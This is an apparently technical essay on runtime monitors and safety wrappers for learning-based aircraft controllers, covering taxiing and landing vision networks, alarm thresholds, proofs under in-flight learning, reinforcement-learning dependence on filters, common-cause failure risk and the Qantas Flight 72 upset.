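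### Images unlike the training data

An input monitor is meant to detect conditions in which a network is likely to fail. For taxiing, one such condition is the time of day. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes simulator tests of a taxiing network in which a run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline. Even with this generous limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Early morning images were darker than those used in training, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow was clearly visible in the images. A monitor can measure brightness and contrast directly, but a shadow is harder to describe with a simple number.

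An unusual image is not always dangerous. He and colleagues placed a black square on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. They found that it made no difference in many places but was risky near the horizon and especially near the front wheel, an area they suspect the network uses to locate the centreline. Their monitor therefore detects the obstruction with conventional software, compares its location with a map of the risky regions, and calculates a risk value. A monitor that reacted to any spot above a certain size would stop the aircraft unnecessarily much more often.

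### The network's internal activity

Some errors can be detected from the values that a network calculates between its input and output. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues recorded the values of 160 neurons in TaxiNet for 5,554 images. They used decision-tree learning to find combinations of values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules has eight conditions, the first being that neuron 85 in the first of the three layers has a value of −0.998 or less. The network was wrong on all 755 images that met these conditions, though the rule does not explain why these neurons matter.

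The researchers then applied the best-supported rules to 11,108 images and rejected 1,983 of them, or 18 percent. On the remaining images, the network chose the right one of three heading categories 76 percent of the time, up from 70 percent, and the right one of five position categories 66 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. The published counts imply that the network had chosen the right heading category for 840 of the rejected images, though its heading error on some of these may still have been larger than 5 degrees. The improvement is modest given how many images were rejected.

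In the model, when an image is rejected, the system takes another picture and aborts only after ten rejections in a row. If each picture had an independent 18 percent chance of rejection, an abort would happen about three times in 100 million. But successive pictures of the same taxiway are very similar, so the cause of one rejection will often cause the next. The analysis also assumes that images seen in operation follow the same distribution as the test images, which excludes many of the surprises a wrapper is meant to handle.

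Even a monitor that detected every large estimation error would be an inexact measure of danger. An aircraft in the middle of the runway has time to recover from a large error, but near the edge even a small error may take it off the runway. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) compared TaxiNet's errors with the states from which the aircraft later left the runway, and found that they matched poorly. Disagreement among several networks, another widely used warning sign, did not predict these failures accurately either.

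### Consistency between outputs

Networks for landing often find several points on the runway, so a monitor can cross-check them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that marks known runway points, such as the corners, and estimates its uncertainty about each. Because a network can report low uncertainty and still be badly wrong on unfamiliar images, Valentin and colleagues added a check adapted from one that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals.

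The check uses the known shape of the runway. Four corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation consist of only six numbers, and the two surplus coordinates make the check possible. The software finds the six numbers that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should appear, and compares these locations with the network's estimates. If the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties, it rejects the result. If other instruments supply the orientation, five coordinates are surplus instead of two.

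The check cannot detect some faults. If the network marks all four runway corners where they would appear from a different aircraft position, the corners fit perfectly but give the wrong position. For example, the network could mark the corners of an identical parallel runway.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates how large an undetected error could be. Its protection level is a bound that the true error exceeds only with a specified small probability, even if a fault has passed the check. If the bound is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the aircraft must use other instruments. A finite bound requires restricting which combinations of points can be faulty, since an arbitrary fault could move the estimate any distance without detection. This assumption is more demanding for a network than for satellites,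 because one misreading of an image can affect every point at once. The results come from calculations for a representative runway, not from flights.

### Where to set the threshold

Most of these monitors compare some number with a threshold. A low threshold catches more hazards but causes more nuisance interventions.

Suppose a monitor compares the network's cross-track error with a GPS position once a second. When everything works, the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 m. A dangerous fault shifts it by 4 m. If the differences are normally distributed and independent from one second to the next, a five-minute taxi with 300 checks gives these results.

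| Alarm threshold | Needless alarms per taxi | Chance of missing the fault at one check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 13.7 | 2% |
| 3 m | 0.8 | 16% |
| 4 m | 0.02 | 50% |

If the fault occurs on one taxi in 1,000, the 3 m threshold produces about 800 needless alarms for every real fault. Nearly all of a monitor's alarms can therefore be false even when it seems accurate on individual checks.

With the 2 m threshold, requiring two alarms in a row cuts needless interventions from 13.7 to about 0.6 per taxi, and the monitor still catches the fault within its first two checks about 95 percent of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because low sun or a shadow can disturb many checks in a row.

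### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about how long something lasts or how soon it must happen. R2U2, a monitoring system that He and colleagues used around the taxiing network, checks such rules while the aircraft moves, typically once or ten times a second. One rule concerns heading error. In words, whenever the heading error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 degrees or less within 9 seconds. In symbols, with he for the heading error, this is

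□( |he| > 10° → ◇[0, 9 s] |he| ≤ 8° )

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then", and the diamond means "at some moment in the interval shown". An error that jumps to 12 degrees and falls to 7 after six seconds satisfies the rule, but one that stays at 11 degrees violates it. He and colleagues print the formula with an "until" operator instead. Read strictly, that version would also be violated whenever the error was between 8 and 10 degrees, which does not match the rule's intended meaning.

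Other rules keep taxi speed below 5 m/s, ignore out-of-range outputs that last less than two seconds, or allow at most three such outputs in 20 seconds. Engineers can read and verify these rules far more easily than a set of neuron values.

The heading rule also has two weaknesses. It may take nine seconds to detect a violation, during which an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees would move almost 8 m sideways. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose instead checking the paths the aircraft could take over the next few seconds. They use a form of temporal logic that gives a numerical margin, so the wrapper can detect an approaching violation. The more serious weakness is that the heading error is the network's own estimate. If the network keeps reporting an error of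 zero, the rule is satisfied wherever the aircraft is going. He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would add GPS and runway maps.

### Runway detection tests in 2026

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how three monitors perform separately and together. The learning component was a small network that draws a box around the runway in a landing image. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, from runways that were not in the training set.

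The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third compared numbers from just before the network's output with the ranges recorded during correct detections. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported figures.

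| Monitor | Wrong and accepted (% of all images) | Right but rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach position | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together removed 48 percent of the errors, but they also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 41 percent of the errors. The network was therefore only slightly more likely to be right on the images the wrapper accepted than on all images.

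This comparison slightly understates the position monitor's performance, because that monitor should reject an approach outside the permitted range even if the network finds the runway. The image monitor was also deliberately simple.

The team then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The image monitor rejected all of them, but the internal monitor missed most of the errors, so the network's output was both wrong and accepted on 77 percent of all images. But with the mildest noise, the image monitor rejected nearly every image, including the 68 percent that the network had got right. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the image monitor caught only about a sixth of these.

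Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They judged each image separately, but a real landing approach provides many images. A wrapper could therefore still work if the monitors rejected some of them, though not if they rejected every runway image throughout a foggy approach.

### Whether a simpler monitor exists

Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. In perception, a monitor that could check every output would seem to need the same ability as the network. A monitor learned from data, as in the neuron rules, is another component that is hard to verify.

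A monitor can use an independent sensor such as GPS, so it does not have to interpret images. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that, in simulations, a GPS backup greatly reduced the number of states from which TaxiNet failed. The extra software slowed the system from 33 to 25 updates per second.

GPS is not accurate enough to steer the aircraft, but it is accurate enough for the monitor, which can check a weaker property than the one the network has to achieve. A position accurate to 3 m is not good enough to hold the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but it can show that the aircraft is approaching an edge 8 m away. The backup can also be simple, because a taxiing aircraft can stop.

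Neither advantage fully applies to landing. Bruvik and colleagues want vision-based landing particularly for places where GPS is unavailable or unreliable. An aircraft also cannot stop in the air. It can abandon the approach and climb away, but it must eventually land somewhere.

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the network operates. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and a single, fully visible runway. Conventional software can check many such conditions if it has the right sensors, but Dario and colleagues had no weather information in their dataset and could test only the limits on position and attitude. The restriction removes some hazards, but it means the system can be used less often, and the network still makes mistakes within the permitted conditions.

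These replies largely answer the objection for taxiing with good GPS, but not for landing by camera alone. The geometric check on the runway corners is simple enough to verify, but it cannot distinguish the right runway from an identical one beside it.

The neuron rules and the map of risky lens regions are also limited because each describes one particular trained network. If the network kept learning in service, the rules and the map could become wrong even though the monitor had not changed.

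## What the wrapper can guarantee while the software keeps learning

Unlike the neuron rules and the map of risky lens regions, the proofs behind switching wrappers and safety filters don't depend on facts about the learning component, so further learning doesn't invalidate them. But they assume facts about the aircraft that may no longer be true after the aircraft changes, which is when learning in flight is most useful.

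### Why the proof survives learning

Let x be the state of the aircraft at the start of a cycle, u the learning component's command, and W(x, u) the command that the wrapper sends to the controls. If F gives the state one cycle later and R is the recoverable set, the central step of the switching proof is

if x ∈ R, then F(x, W(x, u)) ∈ R for every command u

Here a recovery already under way counts as part of the state. The aircraft also stays inside the allowed set during the cycle.

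Learning in flight can change the command u that the software gives in a particular state, but the step above covers every u. The proof therefore still holds after any change that learning makes to the component, even if the learning never converges or the new parameters are worse than the old ones.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) puts wrappers around simulated spacecraft, and its equations have the same structure. The safe set depends on the limits, the spacecraft's dynamics and, in some versions, the backup controller. The neural network only supplies the command that the wrapper checks.

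A proof about the network itself holds only while its weights stay the same, so it must be repeated if the network learns anything new. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, proved that a small network would eventually bring one spacecraft to the docking region around another, which a wrapper cannot guarantee. To make the proof manageable, they cut the network's hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and the starting distance from 150 m to 5 m.

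A guarantee that covers every command must also cover outputs that are not valid numbers. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) reports 487 simulations of research code for the F-15's learning controller, run with different gains. Slightly more than half produced "not a number", a marker that computers use for undefined results. The code had passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size.

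In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether the "not a number" marker (NaN) is larger or smaller than a number always gives "false". A clamp written as "if the command exceeds the limit, send the limit" therefore lets NaN through. A wrapper written as "if the command is within the limits, pass it, otherwise use the backup" rejects it. The mathematical proof covers bad commands like this from the learning component only if the code also handles them correctly.

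### When the aircraft has changed

Damage changes F, the aircraft's response, which the proof uses at every step. In the altitude example, the aircraft was descending at 50 m/s and the backup could produce a net upward acceleration of 19.6 m/s², so it had to take over about 100 m above the floor. If damage halves that acceleration to 9.8 m/s², the pull-up itself takes twice as much height, and the backup has to take over about 169 m above the floor.

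| Net upward acceleration | Height at which the backup must take over | Result if it takes over at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 m/s² | 100 m | levels off 11 m above the floor |
| 9.8 m/s² | 169 m | levels off 53 m below the floor |
| 4.9 m/s² | 307 m | levels off 180 m below the floor |
| 2.45 m/s² | 582 m | levels off 435 m below the floor |

With half its acceleration, the aircraft would pass through the floor at 32 m/s even though the wrapper had followed its rule correctly, because the rule was written for an aircraft with twice that acceleration.

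Correct figures may also come too late. With this backup, an aircraft 120 m above the floor is recoverable before the damage but not after it. The proof assumes that the aircraft starts in the recoverable set, and damage can instantly put it outside that set.

After damage, the learning component can also fly the aircraft better than the backup, in which case switching to the backup makes things worse. This was largely not a problem in the F-15 flights, because the pilots could still fly the aircraft with a frozen stabilator and the network off. Learning would help more with a fault that the conventional controller could not handle, but the wrapper would then have no safe controller to switch to.

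The computer scientist John Rushby doubts that engineers can get around this by stating in advance what damage they will allow for. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, he argues that certification of any control system rests on some assumption about damage. Certifying the system for damage within that assumption is an ordinary problem, but for any other damage engineers can offer only weak evidence from simulations. He thinks it is almost impossible to state a useful assumption. One that allows for the loss of part of a wing or tail surface, for example, must also cover whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. Rushby concludes that engineers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft.

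He also considers removing the wrapper when the aircraft is damaged, so that the learning controller can try anything. That would require either an automatic switch, which he thinks nobody could certify, or a manual one, which he thinks pilots would never use.

One answer to Rushby is that a wrapper needs only a bound on the effect of damage, such as the least upward acceleration the backup will have, rather than a list of possible damage. Engineers could design for 9.8 m/s² from the start, whatever had reduced the aircraft's acceleration to that level. This works well for the altitude example, where one number describes the backup, but a real aircraft needs many such numbers.

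The margin also makes the wrapper take over earlier than necessary when the aircraft is healthy. A wrapper that takes over at 169 m would act about 1.6 seconds before an undamaged aircraft's last moment for recovery, slightly more than the 1.5 seconds that the designers of Auto GCAS used to define a nuisance. If the margin allowed for only a quarter of the normal acceleration, the wrapper would act more than four seconds before that moment.

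A wrapper could instead estimate in flight what the backup can still do and recalculate the recoverable set, but getting the right data in time is difficult. For example, a steady descent provides little evidence of how hard the aircraft could pull up.

Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* gives an extreme example of uninformative data. Recursive least squares is a common method that updates a model with each new measurement. Tiwari constructed measurements that contained almost no information about the unknown parameters, and the method's estimate hardly moved from its starting value. With random variations of 0.1 percent in the data, the error was still 10 percent after 10,000 updates, or about two minutes at the F-15 network's rate of 80 per second. Tiwari found that the adaptive flight controllers he was studying came close to this worst case. Scaling up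 the data made the estimates converge faster.

Flight tests show how estimation can go wrong on a real aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes 36 trials on a Cessna Citation II business jet between November 2022 and December 2023. The software started with no model of the aircraft and learned both a model and how to control pitch or roll rate in flight. It normally began with 20 seconds of deliberate control movements to generate useful data. An aircraft descending at 50 m/s would lose a kilometre of altitude in that time.

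The team judged 29 trials successful. In two of the failures, the software estimated model parameters with the wrong sign, and in one of these its commands were also reversed. A wrapper that relied on such an estimate could make the aircraft's situation worse.

The Citation trials also tested what happens when the aircraft changes during learning. The controller coped in all three trials in which the pilots extended the flaps to 15 degrees and then retracted them, but failed in both trials in which they continued to 40 degrees. It worked when the flaps were at 40 degrees from the start, although the response oscillated slightly. The team did not test engine failures, and its simulated robustness checks varied the aircraft's aerodynamic properties by at most 10 percent. The flights are impressive evidence that software can learn to control a jet in the air, but they do not show that it could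 do so after serious damage.

Estimating the recoverable set also puts learning inside the wrapper. The independence argument does not cover errors in the wrapper itself, so engineers would need a reliable bound on the estimation error and would have to shrink the recoverable set by that bound.

A third possibility is to carry several backups. If one uses the elevator and another uses engine thrust, the aircraft is recoverable whenever either would work. Adding a backup can enlarge the recoverable set but never shrink it, provided that the wrapper picks one that works. A second means of control helped the crew of a DC-10 at Sioux City, who kept some control through differential engine thrust after losing all hydraulics. But the wrapper has to determine how the damage has affected the aircraft before it can choose a backup. Rushby's response to the DC-10 accident is that a better aircraft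 would have been preferable to adaptive control.

He is more positive about learning software on an undamaged aircraft, where it could improve trim and reduce the number of gain schedules, which is often as high as 30. The wrapper could consist of simple conventional controllers, which would need fewer schedules because they would only have to be safe. The wrapper's model would still describe the aircraft, so the guarantee would be much stronger than after damage, but the benefit of learning would be smaller.

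### When the wrapper interrupts the learning

The F-15's network changed its weights in response to a learning signal. Larson and colleagues give the signal as

Z = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

where e is the error between the desired and actual motion, and the constants are learning gains. The weights change at a rate proportional to Z times the network's inputs, and a further term restrains their growth.

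If a wrapper clips the network's command, the aircraft may not respond enough to remove the error. The learning law then keeps increasing the weights, and the integral in Z keeps growing, although the extra command has no effect. Control engineers call this build-up windup.

In a simplified case with Kp = Ki = 1, no derivative term, a constant network input and nothing to restrain the weights, the command reaches its limit and an error of 2 degrees per second persists for three seconds. The error then reverses to −2, but the weights keep growing in the old direction for another two seconds because the integral is still positive. The command takes 6.4 seconds from the reversal to return to the limit, and until then the controls do not respond to the new error.

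Freezing the weights while the command is at its limit would prevent most of this build-up, which is why the F-15's floating limiter sent the network a signal to stop learning. The signal also kept the network's command from running away, so the slowly moving window could catch up with it after a small excess. In the simplified case, freezing only the weights during the three seconds would reduce the delay to four seconds, and freezing the integral as well would remove the delay.

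The drawback is that learning stops when the aircraft may need a large correction. The drone controller of Raguse and colleagues avoids this by including the filter's correction in the reference model, so learning can continue. Both solutions need a signal from the wrapper to the learning component, which does not learn well without it, although the safety proof still holds.

Software that learns a model of the aircraft can also be misled by the wrapper's corrections. Suppose it commands the nose down and the wrapper pulls the nose up. If the software pairs its own command with the aircraft's response, it may learn that a nose-down command raises the nose. The Citation software instead used the measured positions of the control surfaces, so a wrapper's correction would appear in its data as an ordinary control movement.

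Disconnecting the learning component can also jolt the aircraft. A network may be supplying a steady correction that keeps a damaged aircraft in trim. When the network is disconnected, this correction disappears, and the conventional controller needs time to replace it. NASA had pilots evaluate such disengagements in the simulator, and the results were acceptable.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a fader, which changes gradually from one controller to the other. They also suggest letting the adaptive software learn before it takes control, so that it does not have to start with deliberate control movements. A fader is useful for a planned handover but risky after a fault. If the output of the F-15's network were stuck at 52 degrees per second squared, fading it out evenly over one second could add 26 degrees per second of pitch rate. The floating limiter cut the network off after a tenth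 of a second, which allowed only about 5 degrees per second.

### Guarantees on the learning law itself

Engineers can also try to prove that the learning will remain stable. They usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that depends on both the tracking error and the error in the weights. Larson and colleagues report that such a proof guarantees bounded errors and weights for the F-15's network.

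A simplified version with one axis and one weight shows how the argument works. Let e be the tracking error, β the network's input, and q the difference between the current weight and the ideal one. Let ε be the part of the aircraft's behaviour that even the ideal weight could not reproduce. Suppose that

de/dt = −k·e + q·β + ε

and that the weight changes according to

dq/dt = −G·β·e

where k is a positive constant and G is the learning gain. Now take V = e² + q²/G. The terms that contain q cancel, leaving

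dV/dt = −2k·e² + 2·e·ε

V therefore falls whenever |e| is greater than |ε|/k. With k = 2 per second and |ε| at most 1 degree per second squared, V falls whenever |e| is above 0.5 degrees per second.

When the error is smaller, V can rise and the weights can drift. The F-15's learning law included an extra term to limit this growth. That term is needed to prove that the weights stay bounded.

A bounded error can still be too large. If ε is zero and the error starts at zero, the proof guarantees only that the error never exceeds the initial weight error divided by √G. If damage makes the weight wrong by 20 units, this limit is 10 degrees per second with G = 4 and 2 degrees per second with G = 100. Faster learning therefore lowers the limit, but the equations leave out delays and limits on the control surfaces, which are among the things that make fast learning dangerous. The proof also assumes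 that the ideal weight is constant, so it does not cover damage that is still getting worse.

Thompson and colleagues similarly object that such bounds usually rest on assumptions that restrict the adaptation or make the aircraft unrealistically simple.

Tiwari used a computer to search for proofs about a controller similar to the F-15's. He fixed the form of the Lyapunov function as e² + b·(∫e dt)², and a solver found suitable constants. Let δ be the network's approximation error, the difference between its output and the correction the damaged aircraft needs. He proved three results on the model:

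- If δ² never exceeds 1, the tracking error keeps returning to a level where e² is at most 1.
- Without any bound on δ, e² keeps returning, at least in the limit, to 0.05·δ² or less.
- The weights stay bounded if the damage and the network's basis functions, which turn the aircraft's motion into inputs, are constant.

Like the wrapper's proof, the first two results hold for any initial weights and any type of damage, and they do not depend on the learning law. But they guarantee less. The error can exceed the bound between returns, while the safety property must hold at every moment. The bound also grows with the network's mistakes. For a mistake of 250 degrees per second squared, the size of the hardover in the floating limiter example, the second result allows an error of about 56 degrees per second.

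Tiwari considers constant damage a reasonable assumption but constant basis functions a strong one. The basis functions normally change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres, so the third result hardly applies when a pilot is trying to recover. The exact numbers also need some caution, because the constants in the second result correspond to an integral gain of 10 and a proportional gain of 5, while the paper's gains for roll are 12.25 and 4.95, and those for pitch and yaw differ more.

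Alongside a wrapper, these proofs can still help engineers design a controller that rarely needs an intervention, and their assumptions can become conditions for a monitor to check. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend monitors for violated assumptions and lost stability, limits on the range of each learned parameter, and a measure of confidence that the weights have converged. Rushby suggests limiting the adaptation to small changes. The conventional controller can then guarantee stability on that assumption, although the limit would also prevent the large changes that serious damage may require.

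### Training with the wrapper active

Software that trains by reinforcement learning with a wrapper in place may come to depend on it. The wrapper corrects an unsafe command before it can do harm, and the software receives its reward for the corrected outcome. Unless engineers add a penalty for unsafe commands, training may do little to reduce them.

Hamilton and colleagues looked for dependence on the wrapper in 880 separately trained controllers, which had to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, the team tested them with the wrapper on and off. The controllers "sometimes" became dependent, and whether they did could vary with the random numbers that started the training.

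Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *CBF-RL*, using a barrier-function filter and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One part of their penalty applies when the proposed command violates the barrier condition, and the other increases with the size of the filter's correction. The table compares the success rates. The docking results are for one training algorithm and a wrapper that simulated its backup.

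| Task | Training | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking (Hamilton and colleagues) | Wrapper | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking (Hamilton and colleagues) | Wrapper and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking (Hamilton and colleagues) | Wrapper | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking (Hamilton and colleagues) | Wrapper and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Obstacle course (Yang and colleagues) | Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
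| Obstacle course (Yang and colleagues) | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The penalty usually reduced the dependence but did not always remove it. On the obstacle course, an agent trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than an agent trained with neither filter nor penalty, which succeeded 51.4 percent of the time. In the docking study, training without a wrapper but with a penalty for breaking the limits was consistently among the best methods. Training without a wrapper is possible in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not on an aircraft in flight.

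Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to remove the filter after training, and their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. For an aircraft, a success rate of 92.7 percent is a reason to keep the wrapper. Their method would be more useful there for training software that needs fewer corrections.

More recent work mostly favours training the software with the wrapper it will have in operation. In *FAITH* (2026), software that trained without experiencing the filter's effect on its commands performed worse because it did not adapt to the filter. It was also slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the software learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

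*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed a wrapper and its penalty from the training of simulated controllers. Without them, a measure of the state's deviation roughly doubled for a pole balanced on a cart and tripled for a four-rotor drone. The experiment removed both together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Training with a filter can also reduce the number of corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated drifting car needed heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that software can learn the best safe behaviour while a filter enforces the limits, so a filter need not permanently restrict what the software can achieve. The theorem shows that this is possible in principle, but doesn't guarantee that a particular training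 run will find the best safe behaviour.

These results point to a problem for wrappers that adjust to damage. If the wrapper tightens its limits in flight, software trained with the old limits may trigger many more interventions until it adapts.

The wrapper's proof holds even if the learning component issues an unsafe command in every cycle, so it still holds if the software comes to depend on the wrapper. But software that keeps learning in service without a penalty for interventions may rely on the wrapper more with each flight. The F-15's solution, which stops learning during an intervention, does not help because the software cannot learn from the intervention. Reinforcement learning software could instead record the intervention, with the corrected command and a penalty, and use it in later training.

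## How wrappers fail and how much risk they remove

A wrapper's safety proof is valid only while its assumptions are true, and sensors, computers and backups all sometimes fail. To judge how much protection a wrapper gives, engineers have to estimate how often an accident would still happen.

### The risk calculation

A dangerous demand occurs when the learning component's commands would cause an accident unless the wrapper intervened. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 flight hours, and the wrapper misses one demand in 10,000. If d is the rate of demands and m the probability of a miss, then

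accident rate = d × m = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Suppose a learning component makes a dangerous demand once in 1,000 hours, the wrapper misses one such demand in 10,000, and each miss causes an accident. The result is one accident in 10 million hours. The wrapper has cut the risk by a factor of 10,000, but the rate is still a hundred times the usual target for catastrophic failures of large aircraft, which is one in a billion hours. To meet the target, the wrapper would have to miss no more than one demand in a million, or the component would have to make dangerous demands no more than once in 100,000 hours.

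So the component's own reliability still matters. If the component came to rely on the wrapper and made a dangerous demand every hour, the same wrapper would allow an accident every 10,000 hours.

### Faults that disable the wrapper too

Multiplying d by m is correct only if m is the probability of a miss in the situations that produce demands. A single fault can both cause a demand and disable the wrapper. If one altimeter supplies both the learned autopilot and the monitor, a false reading can make the autopilot dive and the monitor accept the dive. A fault in a shared processor or power supply can have the same effect.

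Let s be the share of demands whose cause also disables the wrapper. The formula becomes

accident rate = d × [ s + (1 − s) × m ]

| Share of demands that also disable the wrapper | Accident rate per hour | About one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 910,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,000 hours |

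In the last row, a better monitor would make almost no difference. Even if it caught all the other demands, there would still be an accident every 100,000 hours. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that engineers identify every dependency between the monitor and the component, and include the monitor's contribution to hazards in the safety analysis of the whole system.

Controllers on separate hardware can still fail together, because some situations are difficult for any controller. Severe turbulence, for example, could upset a learned controller and also make the backup need more height to recover. Suppose two controllers each fail in one demand out of 1,000, but all their failures occur in the most difficult 1 percent of situations, where each fails 10 percent of the time. Even if they fail independently within those situations, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as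 often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplication is still valid. One of its examples is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design contained no faults.

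Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system's design has any fault. If both numbers are known, the probability that both systems fail on the same random demand is at most p_A × p_B. Both can fail only if the simple design has a fault. A design fault is present on every demand or on none, so a failure of the complex system on one demand gives no information about whether the simple system has a fault. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

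This is a good reason to keep a wrapper simple enough to prove correct. The proof is evidence that p_B is small, whereas showing that m is small would take a very large number of tests. Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to aircraft monitors, including the risk that a monitor acts when it should not.

But Littlewood and Rushby's model leaves out hardware failures, and assessors never know its two probabilities exactly. The same mistake may also affect both estimates. For example, a hazard that everyone overlooked would make both systems look better than they are. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system, citing an Airbus A330 accident.

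### When the intervention causes the harm

A nuisance intervention can itself cause an accident. If such interventions occur at a rate w, and each has a probability h of causing an accident, then

accident rate = d × m + w × h

If a nuisance intervention occurs once in 1,000 hours and one in 1,000 of these interventions leads to an accident, the second term is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the risk from missed demands. A more sensitive monitor could then make the aircraft less safe. If it halved the missed demands but doubled the nuisance interventions, it would remove a risk of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and add one of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

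Brat and Pai suggest that engineers may tolerate more false warnings from a monitor whose job is more critical to safety. This is reasonable for a warning light or a wrapper that stops a taxiing aircraft, but harder to justify when a false alarm triggers a hard pull-up with another aircraft overhead. Brat and Pai also require a wrapper to be "benign", meaning that it does only what its designers intend and does not harmfully interfere with the system it monitors.

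### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a protective function injured more than a hundred people on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that was flying normally, cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. No learning software was involved. This account comes from *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The aircraft's flight control computers monitored the angle of attack and pushed the nose down if the angle became high enough to risk a stall. A separate function countered the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. Three sensor units supplied the angle of attack. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three to find errors.

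If the value from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit. Otherwise, they accepted the next readings as valid after the 1.2 seconds.

This worked for a single false spike and for most series of spikes. On Flight 72, however, unit 1 produced a short spike that started the 1.2-second period and another that was present when the period ended. Unit 1 then gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave the true value, 2.3 degrees. The average was about 26 degrees, so the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The stall protection contributed four of those degrees and the pitch-up compensation contributed six.

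For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The duplicate computers protected the aircraft against a broken computer, but not against a flaw they all shared. After the first dive, a monitoring channel in the first computer detected a discrepancy in the elevator position, and other computers took over its work. Less than three minutes after that dive, the aircraft pitched down again. The second computer was now in charge, using the same algorithm and receiving the same false data.

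The designers' safety assessment listed a pitch-down caused by a falsely high angle of attack, but did not identify this sequence of spikes as a possible cause. They had introduced the flaw while correcting another problem they had found in flight tests before the aircraft entered service. The sensor manufacturer had not predicted the spikes either. According to the ATSB, this type of sensor failure occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

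Other design decisions limited the harm. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds, and the pitch-up compensation was inactive at approach speeds. In the manufacturer's simulations, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height after a false stall intervention just above 500 feet, even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

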